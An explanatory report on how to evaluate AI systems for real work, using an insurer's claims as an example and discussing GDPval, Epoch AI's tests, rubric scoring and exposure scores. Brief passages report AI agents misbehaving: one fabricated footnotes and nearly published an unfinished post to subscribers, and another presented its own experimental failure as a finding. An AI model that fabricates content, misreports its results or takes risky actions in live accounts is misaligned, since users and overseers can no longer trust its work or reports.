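All these calculations assume that the evaluator drew the items at random from the cases the system will face, and that the items are independent. Benchmark items rarely meet either condition. Ten items based on one policy may all depend on the same badly drafted clause. Running one item ten times shows whether the system is consistent on that item, but not how it would handle other claims.

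Random sampling can miss rare cases. If 1% of claims involve subsidence, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. The insurer could instead draw a fixed number of claims of each type, then weight the results by how common each type is. That gives it a usable score for subsidence without distorting the overall score.

Small samples can also make a system's abilities look more uneven than they are. *ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) contains 480 questions for 116 occupations, or about four per occupation, based on the publications of regulators, licensing boards and professional bodies. GPT-5.4 answered 60.3% correctly overall, but none of those for actuaries, sheet metal workers, or fish and game wardens. If the model had a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, it would still miss all four in about 2.6% of occupations, or about three of the 116. The zeros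 might reflect real gaps in its knowledge, but they could also be due to chance.

The differences between large groups of occupations are harder to attribute to chance. The leading models scored around 78% to 80% on questions for healthcare practitioners and 36% to 43% on questions for office and administrative support. These questions test a model's knowledge rather than its ability to do the job. Still, an employer of office staff who looked only at the overall score would have expected better answers than the models were likely to give.

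### Whether one task predicts another that looks similar

Evaluators can go wrong when they fill gaps in coverage by analogy. A system that assesses burst-pipe claims well may still assess storm damage badly. In an experiment that Dell'Acqua and colleagues published in 2023, 758 management consultants did realistic business tasks, some of them with access to GPT-4, then a leading model. AI improved the consultants' work on most tasks. On one task that looked similar in difficulty, however, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it.

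The models in the experiment are now outdated, and a current system might do that task easily. The experiment also measured people working with AI, so the loss may partly reflect misplaced trust. Still, it showed that experienced professionals could not reliably tell from a task's appearance whether the models available then would help.

Tests of models on their own provide similar evidence. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) examines models that estimate probabilities for individual cases without any training examples. It reports that performance varied greatly between prediction tasks defined on the same dataset, and that models' ratings of their own skill, based on a description of the task, were comparatively unreliable. If the same holds for claims, a system that is good at predicting from a file whether a claimant will appeal may be poor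 at predicting from the same file whether the claim is fraudulent.

Changing the tasks can also change how models rank. On a leaderboard published by Mercor, five models scored between 79% and 86% on GDPval's public tasks, but between 58% and 65% on an extended version that Mercor built for the same range of occupations. Claude Fable 5 was last of the five on the public tasks and first on the extended ones. The scores may have dropped because the new tasks are harder, or because the public ones were in the models' training data. In either case, someone who chose the model with the highest public score would have picked Grok 4.6, which came third on the extended version.

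### Predicting success from the abilities a task demands

A more promising approach is to describe tasks by what they require instead of by their subject. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the high jump. An athlete's 85% success rate over all attempts is little help in predicting the next jump, but if we know that the athlete can clear two metres, we can make a prediction for any height of the bar.

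In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) built scales of this kind for language models. They wrote 18 rubrics, each describing levels of demand from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how much material it contains, which affect its difficulty but not the ability it needs. They then used a language model to apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

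Next, Zhou and colleagues ran 15 models on the questions and measured each model's ability on each scale, defined as the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Suppose, to simplify, that there are only four scales, and that a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on them while a new task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail, because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the system reaches only 2. An evaluator can check the reason for this prediction, whereas an average score doesn't provide one.

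For more precise predictions, they trained a statistical model on the demand ratings and a measure of how easy each question was to guess. They judged it by AUROC, the chance that it gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question that the AI system got right than to a randomly chosen one that it got wrong. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The average AUROC was 0.84 for new questions from tasks in the training data, 0.81 for new tasks, and 0.75 for entirely new benchmarks.

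A language model that Zhou and colleagues trained on the text of the questions did as well as the predictor based on demand ratings on familiar tasks, but slightly worse on new tasks and much worse on new benchmarks. Demand ratings therefore seem to capture something that carries over to unfamiliar material. But on new benchmarks the predictor still put the two questions in the wrong order about a quarter of the time, and an insurer's claims probably differ from exam questions more than one benchmark differs from another. The predictor's performance also fell most for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The strongest model in the study was OpenAI's o1, now several generations old, so the figures may not hold for current systems.

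Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research for general readers, gives a prediction accuracy of about 88% for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The paper's AUROC figures for those models are 0.88 and 0.87, so the summary may be reporting AUROC as accuracy. This matters to a buyer because an AUROC of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of predictions were right. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been right 71% of the time.

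Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, tested a related idea on coding agents, with their own ratings of each task. They estimated a difficulty for the task and an ability for the agent, which they split into the contribution of the language model and that of the surrounding software. The predicted chance of success depends on the gap between them:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(model ability + software ability − task difficulty))

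When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is 50%. On new tasks from a benchmark included in the training data, predictions that combined two kinds of task description had an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.84. On two benchmarks left out of the training data, the best results were 0.70 and 0.74. A predictor that used only each model's past success rate scored 0.57 and 0.64, while a version fitted to all the results, including the ones it was predicting, scored about 0.91. Ge and colleagues call their predictions for a new benchmark a coarse first estimate, which seems right.

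They also found that the wording of a task reveals only part of its difficulty. Predictions improved when the raters could see the existing code, the tests and a correct solution as well as the problem statement. Similarly, in insurance, the instruction "decide whether the policy covers this claim" is the same for every claim, and nearly all the difficulty is in the documents. An insurer that wanted to predict success would have to rate whole claims rather than the entries on its task list.

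Prunty and colleagues have applied the approach to workplaces. Most employers have no collection of past tasks for a model to rate, so the researchers asked 410 employees in six fields how important each of 18 cognitive capabilities was to their work. They combined the answers with ability profiles of six AI systems to score how well each system suited each activity. The employees rated importance rather than difficulty, so the scores don't test whether a system reaches the level a task requires. Memory, for example, might be essential to a task that needs only a little of it. The activities also needed much the same core capabilities, which may make it hard to use such scores to separate safe tasks from risky ones. Prunty and colleagues present the method as a way to choose what to pilot, not as a replacement for a pilot.

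Ratings on different scales are also hard to compare, since a 3 for logic may be rarer among people than a 3 for social understanding. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes setting levels by the estimated share of the world's population who would answer an item correctly. The level is the negative logarithm of that share, so with base 10, an item that one person in 100 could answer would be at level 2. The estimates rely on a language model to adjust results from particular groups of test-takers to the whole world.

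The insurer has an advantage over most of the employers that Prunty and colleagues had in mind, because it keeps its old claims. It could have a model rate the difficulty of a few hundred of them, compare the ratings with the system's results on the claims it has already tested, and see which untested types are harder than those the system has handled so far. It should test those types next. A type with low predicted difficulty could wait, unless a wrong decision on it would be expensive.

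## How a task becomes a scored test

Once the insurer has chosen which claims to test, it has to turn them into items that somebody can grade. In one real claim from last spring, a pipe burst and a handler had to decide whether the policy covered the damage. Turning this claim into a test item requires four choices, each of which affects what the score means: what goes in the file, what the instruction says, what counts as a good answer, and who or what grades it.

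OpenAI made the same choices on a large scale for its benchmark GDPval. Professionals turned their own work into 1,320 test tasks for 44 occupations, and other professionals graded the results (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025).

### From real work to a test item

OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From these it chose occupations with large total wages whose work it classed as mainly digital. It then recruited people who had worked in those occupations for at least four years (the average was 14), accepting fewer than one applicant in ten.

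Each expert wrote a request based on work they had done, attached any reference files, and supplied a finished result, called the deliverable. This might be a report, spreadsheet, slide deck, design drawing or video. Of the 220 tasks that OpenAI later published, half take an expert five hours or less, and the longest takes 100 hours.

A language model screened each task for obvious problems, such as a request that looked as if it would take only five minutes. At least three people then reviewed it. The first checked that it followed the project's rules. The second, who came from the same occupation, checked that it was typical of the work and that a colleague could complete it with the materials supplied. The third sent it back to its author for revision until it was good enough.

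The second reviewer's check is easy to skip and probably the most useful for the insurer. A handler who writes a test item from an old claim remembers things that aren't in the file, such as a phone call in which the plumber gave the date of the leak. If the item leaves out such a detail, a system can answer correctly only by luck. A second handler who tries to decide the claim from the file alone will notice what is missing.

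Despite this care, the published tasks are a small sample of the work. There are five per occupation, and by OpenAI's count they involve 208 of 1,470 O\*NET tasks (14%). They also involve 26 of 41 broad work activities (63%), so coverage again looks higher when the categories are broader.

### Grading by comparison

Many of these tasks have no single right answer. Two sales presentations, for example, can differ in every slide and both be good. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore asked experts from the relevant occupation to compare deliverables. Each grader saw the request, the reference files and the unlabelled deliverables, one of which was by a human expert, and ranked the deliverables. Each model attempted each published task three times, and three people graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took more than an hour on average.

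The grading was only partly blind, because OpenAI removed the models' names from the files but didn't change the writing style. Its own models' work often contained em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders who recognised an AI system's work may have judged it more harshly or more kindly, and the results don't show which.

The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, produced a deliverable that graders judged better than the expert's or as good in 47.6% of comparisons. This doesn't mean that it did 47.6% of the work. Nor is 50% quite the mark of equality, because the figure includes ties. Suppose that two equally good workers tie in a share *t* of comparisons. Each wins half of the rest, so each one's rate of wins or ties is:

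(1 − *t*) ÷ 2 + *t* = 50% + *t* ÷ 2

If 10% of comparisons were ties, a model as good as the experts would score 55%, so a score of 47.6% would be 7.4 points below equality instead of the apparent 2.4.

The overall figure also leaves out differences that matter to a buyer. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 did so on accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly. An insurer that wanted a model to make coverage decisions might reasonably have preferred GPT-5, although it scored lower overall. Win rates were highest on tasks that take an expert less than two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

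Instructions changed the score too. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a general prompt that told it to check its work thoroughly and to look at its documents as images before submitting them. It then made this visual check in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. A low score may therefore reflect a poor set-up around the model, so the insurer should try to fix simple faults like these before concluding that the model can't do the work.

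Newer models have surpassed these results. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the experts by February 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 was probably better. The scores of 79% to 86% on Mercor's leaderboard can be compared with the original 47.6% only if Mercor graded the same way.

GDPx, whose tasks were made with help from 14 specialist data firms, is much harder. GPT-6.2 Astra leads on it, but Kan and colleagues describe the model as bad at software engineering, so GDPx's overall ranking would also be a poor guide for someone buying a coding agent.

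### How serious the failures were

A win rate counts a slightly dull report and a dangerous piece of advice equally, as one loss each. To measure how serious the losses were, Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate a sample of the deliverables on which GPT-5 had lost to the human expert. They report three of the figures below, the 29% for bad and catastrophic results together, the 3% and the 23%. The other two follow by subtraction.

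| Rating | Approximate share of losses | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable but subpar | 48% | Usable, but the expert's work was better |
| Bad | 26% | Not fit for use |
| Catastrophic | 3% | Harmful or dangerously wrong if anyone used it, such as a wrong diagnosis |
| Model better | 23% | The second expert thought GPT-5 should have won |

These are shares of GPT-5's losses, not of all its work. GPT-5 won 39% of comparisons, so it lost at most 61%, and catastrophic results made up at most about 1.8% of its work (3% of 61%). If a system deciding whether claims are covered made serious errors at that rate, an insurer with 10,000 claims a year could expect up to about 180 such errors. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their formula for the cost of reviewing and redoing a model's work leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

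The ratings have no human baseline, because the graders rated only GPT-5's losses. Experts also make bad mistakes, and the study doesn't show how often. If the insurer ran a similar exercise, it could mix old decisions by its own handlers with the AI's, unlabelled, and have senior staff rate the severity of every error they found.

### What the conversion removes

For each GDPval task, the model receives a request explaining what to produce and the files it needs. OpenAI left out physical work and any task that depends heavily on tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. These exclusions make tasks easier to share and grade, but they remove much of what people do in a working day.

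In the burst-pipe claim, the handler had to look up which version of the policy was in force, notice that the form gave no date for the leak, and ring the claimant. A test item that supplies the right policy and the right date removes much of that work. The model only has to read the exclusions and apply them, which is the part a language model is most likely to do well.

Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of missing context by shortening the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length. They removed details such as where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse and struggled in particular to work out the missing context. The test used an earlier version of the task set, so the size of the drop can't be compared with the main results.

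It is also unclear how well people would have done with the short prompt. The expert who supplied the human deliverable knew the job behind the request and presumably had all the details that the prompt left out. A fairer comparison would be to give the short prompt to another professional who had never seen the task. The experiment does show that GPT-5's original score depended partly on a well-written brief, which someone in an office would have to write.

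Expert graders rated 89% of GDPval's tasks as well specified, meaning the instructions were about as clear and detailed as they would expect at work, and only 8% as underspecified. Plenty of professional work begins with a clear request from a client or manager, and a high GDPval score is reasonable evidence about that kind of work. It is weaker evidence about work on a claims file where nobody has yet said what the problem is.

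Giving a system a ready-made set of documents may change which job it is doing. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of writing a grant review. A reviewer who is given selected papers is doing different work from one who has to search the whole archive, because whoever selected the papers has already decided which evidence matters. The paper recommends that benchmark makers report the materials and tools they supply, the role they give the system (such as decision-maker or assistant) and the point in the workflow at which the test begins.

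### Requirements that nobody checks

The conversion can also lose something when the system's work is graded. Hua and colleagues distinguish the work product that a task requires from the part that the grading examines. They show how much the two can differ with a task from APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark. The system has to write a script that uploads a list of users from a file to a storage service. Six automated tests check that the script runs and puts a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the uploaded list with the original.

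Hua and colleagues made three altered versions of the script that uploaded wrong data, and all three passed the six tests. One added test, which compared the rows, caught all three. Two of the researchers independently examined the test code for all 25 public tasks of this type and found that in 13, a result could change established content from the source data and still pass every test. This does not show that AI systems often make such an error, but a buyer could not tell from a perfect score on those 13 tasks whether the data were right.

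Some unchecked requirements matter more than others, and Hua and colleagues propose judging them by where they come from. If the task's own materials or the benchmark's stated claim include a requirement, failing to check it is a gap, and the makers should either add the check or claim less. In the upload task, the instructions said to upload that particular file, so the missing comparison is a gap. If a requirement comes only from the wider workflow, the score is still valid for what the benchmark claims, but readers shouldn't apply it more broadly. In one GDPval task about managing a grant, for example, signing off and archiving the document belong to the wider process, and the grading doesn't cover them.

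The insurer can go through the burst-pipe item in the same way. Suppose its instruction reads "decide whether the policy covers this claim, and cite the clause", but the grading checks only the yes or no against the answer on record. A system that reached the right answer from the wrong clause would get full marks. This is a gap in the grading because the instruction asked for the clause, and it matters because the claimant's refusal letter will quote that clause. The item also doesn't test whether the decision reaches the payments software in the right format. If the insurer intends to say only that the system decides cover correctly, this omission limits the scope of its conclusion, and it can test the transfer separately.

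Hua and colleagues also point out that work is usually finished only when the next person can use it. An accurate figure with no source is of little use to a reviewer who has to verify it. Test writers can easily forget this requirement because they already know the figure is right.

### Tests drawn from one workplace

An organisation can avoid some of these losses by testing AI on its own work and judging the results as it would judge an employee's. Epoch AI argues that benchmarks need to be quick and automatic to run, which limits them to clean tasks with clear endings. This argument applies only partly to GDPval. Its tasks have clear boundaries, but its main results come from human graders who took over an hour per comparison.

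For the February 2026 article, the Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three tasks from work at the organisation and asked whether the output was good enough to use. One task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch AI's website and to the newsletter platform Substack. One agent could barely copy the text. Another, ChatGPT Atlas, copied it to Substack but made up the footnotes, and its cursor hovered over the button that would send the unfinished post to more than ten thousand subscribers. Current agents may well be better at this. Unlike GDPval, the test included a live account on somebody else's software, where a wrong click has consequences.

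Epoch AI then turned the idea into a larger test. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research project design. Six models each received a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch AI graded the results by hand to its own standards.

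In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Yet if an employee had handed in any of the results, Epoch AI would have rejected it or asked for changes. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that called for judgment. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 received many samples of Epoch AI's house style but still made a chart too crowded to read easily, while a staff designer given the same task made a simple one.

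Newer models did not change this result. In November 2026, Hong found that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, then the top two models on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities, did not meet the standard for Epoch AI employees, and neither did four other models (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

Models can equal experts on GDPval and fail every task at Epoch AI partly because the graders answered different questions. A GDPval grader decides which of two pieces of work is better, so a model can win with work that a manager would send back, as long as the expert's version was worse. Epoch AI's graders decided whether they could use the work as it was. The models at Epoch AI also had to find more of the context themselves. Nobody has run one set of tasks under both conditions, so it's hard to say how much each difference contributes.

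Epoch AI's results are limited by a small sample, eleven tasks with one attempt each, and by a standard that reflects one research organisation's taste in charts. The average also leaves out some successes. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If a test drops each task as AI masters it, its score becomes a poorer measure of how much of the whole job AI can do.

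### Why 65% of a rubric is not 65% of a task

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading a result. A rubric score is usually the share of criteria that the result meets, sometimes with some criteria weighted more than others. Hong and colleagues warn against reading a score of 65% as "about two-thirds automated", because the models may have met mostly the easier criteria, and a person still has to find and fix every mistake in the rest.

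The number of criteria a report meets may matter little, as one of their examples shows. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to test other AI models. It set the limit on the models' output length too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A rubric might give points for running the experiment, tabulating the results and writing them up clearly. A report like this could earn all of those points even though its main conclusion was false.

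The insurer might score the burst-pipe item on ten criteria, such as whether the system identifies the claimant, gives the policy number, states the date of loss, and uses the policy version in force on that date. A system that picks the wrong version could meet the other nine criteria and score 90%, yet refuse a valid claim. That would be worse than no decision, because a busy handler might trust it.

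Meeting every criterion is much harder than meeting most of them. If a system meets each of 20 criteria 95% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of meeting all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In practice, failures tend to cluster because one misread document can cause several failures at once, so perfect results are more common than this calculation suggests. Even so, when a system meets 95% of criteria on average, more than half of its results may still need repair.

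The share of time saved can also be well below the score. Suppose a handler needs an hour to write a report on a complicated loss, and an AI draft meets 65% of the criteria. If the handler spends 25 minutes checking the draft against the file and 20 minutes correcting it, the draft saves 15 minutes, or a quarter of the time. If the errors are hard to find, starting afresh may be quicker. In the second of Ho's tasks, writing an article, the draft from Claude Opus 4.5 was readable after two rounds of feedback and about forty comments, but it had so many small errors that Ho preferred to rewrite it from scratch.

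Two quite different systems can also have the same average score. One might meet 65% of the criteria on each of 100 claims, so every claim needs correction. Another might meet every criterion on 65 claims and none on the other 35. Both score 65%, but the second would save the insurer far more work if handlers could easily tell which claims it got wrong.

Partial credit is useful for measuring progress on tasks that no system can yet complete, and developers can use the pattern of missed criteria to see what to fix. For a decision about deployment, though, the insurer should mark in advance the criteria that a result must meet to be usable. It can then report both the average score and the share of results that meet all of those criteria. JobBench partly does this by giving no points for a chain of reasoning if any step in it fails.

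### Experts, models and software tests as graders

Any score also depends on the grader. Experts are the usual standard for open-ended work, but they often disagree. In GDPval a grader's verdict counts as 1 if the model's work was better, 0 if the human's was better and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts, *H*₁ and *H*₂, is:

agreement = 1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|

Two graders get 1 if they pick the same winner, 0 if they pick opposite winners, and 0.5 if one picks a winner and the other calls a tie. Pairs of experts averaged 71%.

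The 71% agreement rate is a little less than halfway from a baseline of 50% to perfect agreement. Two graders who tossed coins, with no ties, would average 50%. A grader who called every comparison a tie without reading anything would agree with the others at least 50% of the time, because a tie is never more than half a point from any verdict. The 71% also fits with the severity ratings, in which the second expert overturned about 23% of GPT-5's losses.

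Graders agree more often when one side wins most comparisons, even if they are no better at grading. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons. If two graders each picked it at random 12.5% of the time and the human otherwise, they would agree on 78% of comparisons (0.875² + 0.125²). Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement on the weakest models, which they attribute to their work being easier to tell from an expert's. Agreement on a weak system is therefore a poor guide to how consistently the same people would grade a strong one.

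Experts may disagree because one missed an error or because they value different things, such as brevity and completeness. To find out why, the insurer could have two senior handlers independently grade the same 50 letters and then discuss the ones they graded differently. If one of them overlooked something, a second reading will help. If they want different things from a letter, the insurer needs to decide what it wants before it can test whether a system provides it.

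Automated graders, usually language models, are much faster and cheaper. OpenAI trained one for GDPval that agreed with the experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. Measured from a baseline of 50%, however, its agreement with them was about three-quarters as high as their agreement with each other.

Whether that is good enough depends on the kind of errors the grader makes. Random errors mostly cancel out over hundreds of comparisons, so a noisy grader can still rank two systems correctly, but a consistent preference remains however many items the evaluator adds. OpenAI's grader, which uses GPT-5, agreed less with experts when it judged the work of capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to earlier evidence that language models often favour their own output. An evaluator should at least avoid using a model to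 grade itself or its close relatives, and should compare the grader's verdicts with people's separately for each system.

Automated graders can't grade every task. OpenAI marked 12 of its 220 published tasks as ungradable, for reasons such as needing internet access or a programming language other than Python. Its grader also had trouble with sounds other than speech. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and don't regard the grader as a full substitute for them.

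Software tests are the most consistent of the three. A test that compares a system's yes or no with the answer on record gives the same result each time and costs almost nothing to run. It would be the sensible way to grade the decision itself in the burst-pipe claim. But a test checks only what its author thought to write down, as the uploaded list of users shows.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared test results with human review of software in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025). It had an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the human-written tests on 38% of the tasks. METR's reviewers read the code that passed and judged none of it fit to add to the project as it stood. The code often worked as intended, but it had problems such as too few tests of its own, missing documentation or poor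 formatting.

That study was small, and the model it tested is now old. In a follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The changes came from agents released between 2024 and 2025. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. Unlike human programmers, the agents had no chance to respond to the reviews, so some rejected changes might have needed only a quick correction.

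The insurer should probably combine graders. Software can check the decision, the clause and the amount on every item. An automated grader can grade the letters, and senior handlers can grade a random sample of them, including some that the automated grader passed. If the handlers keep finding faults in letters that passed, the insurer should correct the grading before relying on any of the scores.

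## Ways to combine task scores into one figure

After grading its test claims, the insurer has six task scores and must work out what they mean for the system as a whole. The following scores and division of the handlers' time are invented.

| Task | Success rate | Share of handlers' time |
|---|---|---|
| Checking documents | 0.99 | 20% |
| Confirming cover | 0.95 | 20% |
| Assessing evidence | 0.90 | 25% |
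| Setting the amount | 0.92 | 15% |
| Writing to the claimant | 0.98 | 15% |
| Referring suspicious claims | 0.60 | 5% |

The last score is the share of suspicious claims that the system refers to an investigator.

Aggregation means turning a list of task scores into one figure or verdict. In the formulas below, *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores, *n* is the number of tasks, and *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are weights that add up to 1.

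| Rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ) ÷ *n* | 89% |
| Weighted mean (by time) | *w*₁*s*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ | 92.8% |
| Share of tasks at or above 0.95 | number of tasks with *s* ≥ 0.95, divided by *n* | 50% |
| Minimum | the lowest of *s*₁ to *s*ₙ | 60% |
| Product | *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ | 45.8% |

### What each rule assumes

The plain mean gives every task equal weight. For insurance claims, this is hard to defend, because a point gained on writing letters makes up for a point lost on deciding cover. The plain mean may still be good enough for a rough comparison of two systems.

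With a weighted mean, the evaluator chooses how much each task counts. Weighting by time makes sense if the insurer wants to know how much of its handlers' day the system could take on, but it is a poor guide to safety. Referral takes so little time that if the system missed every suspicious claim, the weighted mean would fall only from 92.8% to 89.8%.

The share of tasks that reach a threshold is useful when the insurer can hand over some tasks and keep others. Here three of the six tasks (50%) reach 0.95. The share depends heavily on the threshold. It would be 83% at 0.90 and 33% at 0.96. This rule also treats a score of 0.90 on evidence and 0.60 on referral as the same kind of failure.

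The minimum suits work that is only as good as its weakest part. It ignores the other scores, and it tends to be too low when the scores are noisy. If a system's true success rate were 90% on all six tasks and the insurer tested each with 50 items, the lowest of the six scores would average about 84%.

The product is the chance that a claim goes through all six tasks without an error. It assumes that every claim needs every task, that failures on different tasks are unrelated, and that nobody catches a mistake along the way. The first of these assumptions is plainly wrong for the insurer, because most claims are honest and need no referral. If one claim in 20 is suspicious and the system never refers an ordinary claim by mistake, the share handled correctly throughout is:

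0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.98 × (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.60) = 74.8%

If the system also wrongly referred 3% of ordinary claims, the result would be 72.6%. That is a small change, but an insurer with 10,000 claims a year would send 285 honest claimants to an investigator.

The insurer can also calculate the limits without assuming that failures are unrelated. With no wrong referrals, the share of claims handled correctly must lie between 72%, if no claim has two errors, and 90%, if all the other errors fall on claims where the system has already misjudged the evidence. The 74.8% figure is near the bottom of that range, so errors that cluster on the same claims would raise it.

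### When a good score can offset a bad one

Economists have a formula for how easily one input can replace another. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, apply it to a job that produces reports from software, *A*, and analysts' work, *H*:

output = [*αA*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*)*H*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

The weight *α* is the importance of the software, and *ρ* is how easily software and analysts can replace each other. In the paper's example, the weights are equal and both inputs start at 10, which gives 10 reports. Doubling the software's efficiency raises output to 14.8 reports if software can easily replace analysts (*ρ* = 0.8). Output reaches only 13.3 if *ρ* is −1, because the analysts become the bottleneck.

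The same formula can combine task scores, with one term for each task. At *ρ* = 1 it is the weighted mean. As *ρ* falls, weak scores count for more, and the result approaches the minimum. For the six claims scores with equal weights, it gives:

| *ρ* | Combined score |
|---|---|
| 1 (plain mean) | 89.0% |
| Approaching 0 (sixth root of the product) | 87.8% |
| −1 | 86.4% |
| −10 | 71.4% |
| Approaching minus infinity (minimum) | 60.0% |

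Testing the system won't show the insurer which value to use. The choice depends on what happens when a task goes wrong.

Offsetting is reasonable when gains and losses are of the same kind and fall on the same people. If handlers check everything the system does and the insurer only wants to save their time, ten minutes saved on a letter make up for ten minutes lost correcting an amount. Costs in pounds can also offset each other if the insurer bears them all. The insurer earlier estimated that a wrong cover decision costs £3,000 and a clumsy letter £2, so these scores imply average costs of £150 and 4p per claim. The insurer can add these to get £150.04 per claim, of which perfecting the letters would save only 4p.

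Offsetting makes less sense within a single claim, where a well-written letter doesn't correct a wrong refusal. It is also hard to justify when the harm and the benefit fall on different people. A family whose valid claim the system refuses gains nothing from accurate document checks on other people's claims. For tasks like these, the insurer should set a separate minimum score and average only the remaining tasks.

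### How the counting changes the result

An overall figure can change because of how the evaluator counts, even when the system stays the same. For example, the system refers 60% of suspicious claims, but if the insurer scored the referral task on all claims, the system would be right 98% of the time, because it correctly refers none of the ordinary ones. The plain mean would then rise from 89% to 95.3% and the minimum from 60% to 90%. A system that never referred anything would score 95% on the task by this method.

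Dividing the tasks differently also changes some of the results. If the insurer split letter-writing into three tasks, each with a score of 0.98, the plain mean would rise to about 91%. The time-weighted mean would stay the same as long as the three parts' weights still added up to the original 15%.

Splitting a task can also make the minimum score misleading. Suppose referral consists of spotting the warning signs and then sending the file to the right investigator, and the system succeeds at each step 77.5% of the time. Listing the steps as two tasks raises the minimum from 60% to 77.5%, although the system refers no more suspicious claims. The product of the scores doesn't change, because 0.775 × 0.775 is about 0.60.

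The evaluator also has to decide how to handle untested tasks. If the insurer had no items for evidence or referral, the mean of the other four scores would be 96%. Leaving out a task amounts to assuming that the system does it as well as it does the others on average, which is optimistic if the insurer left it out because it was hard to test. It would be more honest to give a range, from 64% if the two missing tasks count as complete failures to 97.3% if they count as perfect.

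Steele and Cruz used a week of requests to Anthropic's Claude to estimate how much of each occupation's work AI could do. About 85% of the tasks had no recorded requests, so they assumed that AI could take on 5% of each of these. For many occupations, the estimate depends largely on that assumption.

### Exposure scores

Exposure scores are probably the most influential figures produced by adding up tasks. Sam Manning of the research organisation GovAI explains in *Predicting AI's Impact on Work* that a task is generally "exposed" if AI could be meaningfully helpful with it, and that an occupation is more exposed if a larger share of its tasks are exposed.

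The best-known scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Eloundou and colleagues, with Manning among them. They counted a task as exposed if access to a language model would cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering quality. People and a language model made these ratings from O\*NET descriptions. In the version that Eloundou and colleagues prefer, a task counts fully if the model alone would be enough and half if it would also need extra software:

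exposure = (tasks exposed to the model alone + ½ × tasks that also need extra software) ÷ all tasks

Suppose a model alone could halve the time for checking documents and writing letters, and could do the same for the cover and amounts tasks if it were linked to the policy database. Claims handling would then have an exposure of (2 + ½ × 2) ÷ 6, or 50%. This figure is a plain mean of the ratings. It doesn't measure how often the system would be wrong, and a handler would still have to read the letters it drafts.

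On these scores, about 80% of US workers have at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% have at least half. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research lab Cohere Labs, traces how later studies have used the scores for questions the scores can't settle, such as which workers need protection. The ratings are based on American jobs and a model from early 2023. O\*NET has no separate category for the data workers who help build AI systems, many of whom are outside the US.

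Updating the ratings may not be enough. Lund and colleagues report that when Yin and colleagues gave the same rubric to three newer models, their average exposure ratings differed by a factor of 3.6. The ratings differed most for supervisory jobs and jobs that mix mental and physical work. Judgment and relationships matter a great deal in these jobs, and a list of separate tasks describes them least well. Eloundou and colleagues had themselves warned that if dividing jobs into tasks misrepresents how people work, "our exposure analysis would largely be invalidated".

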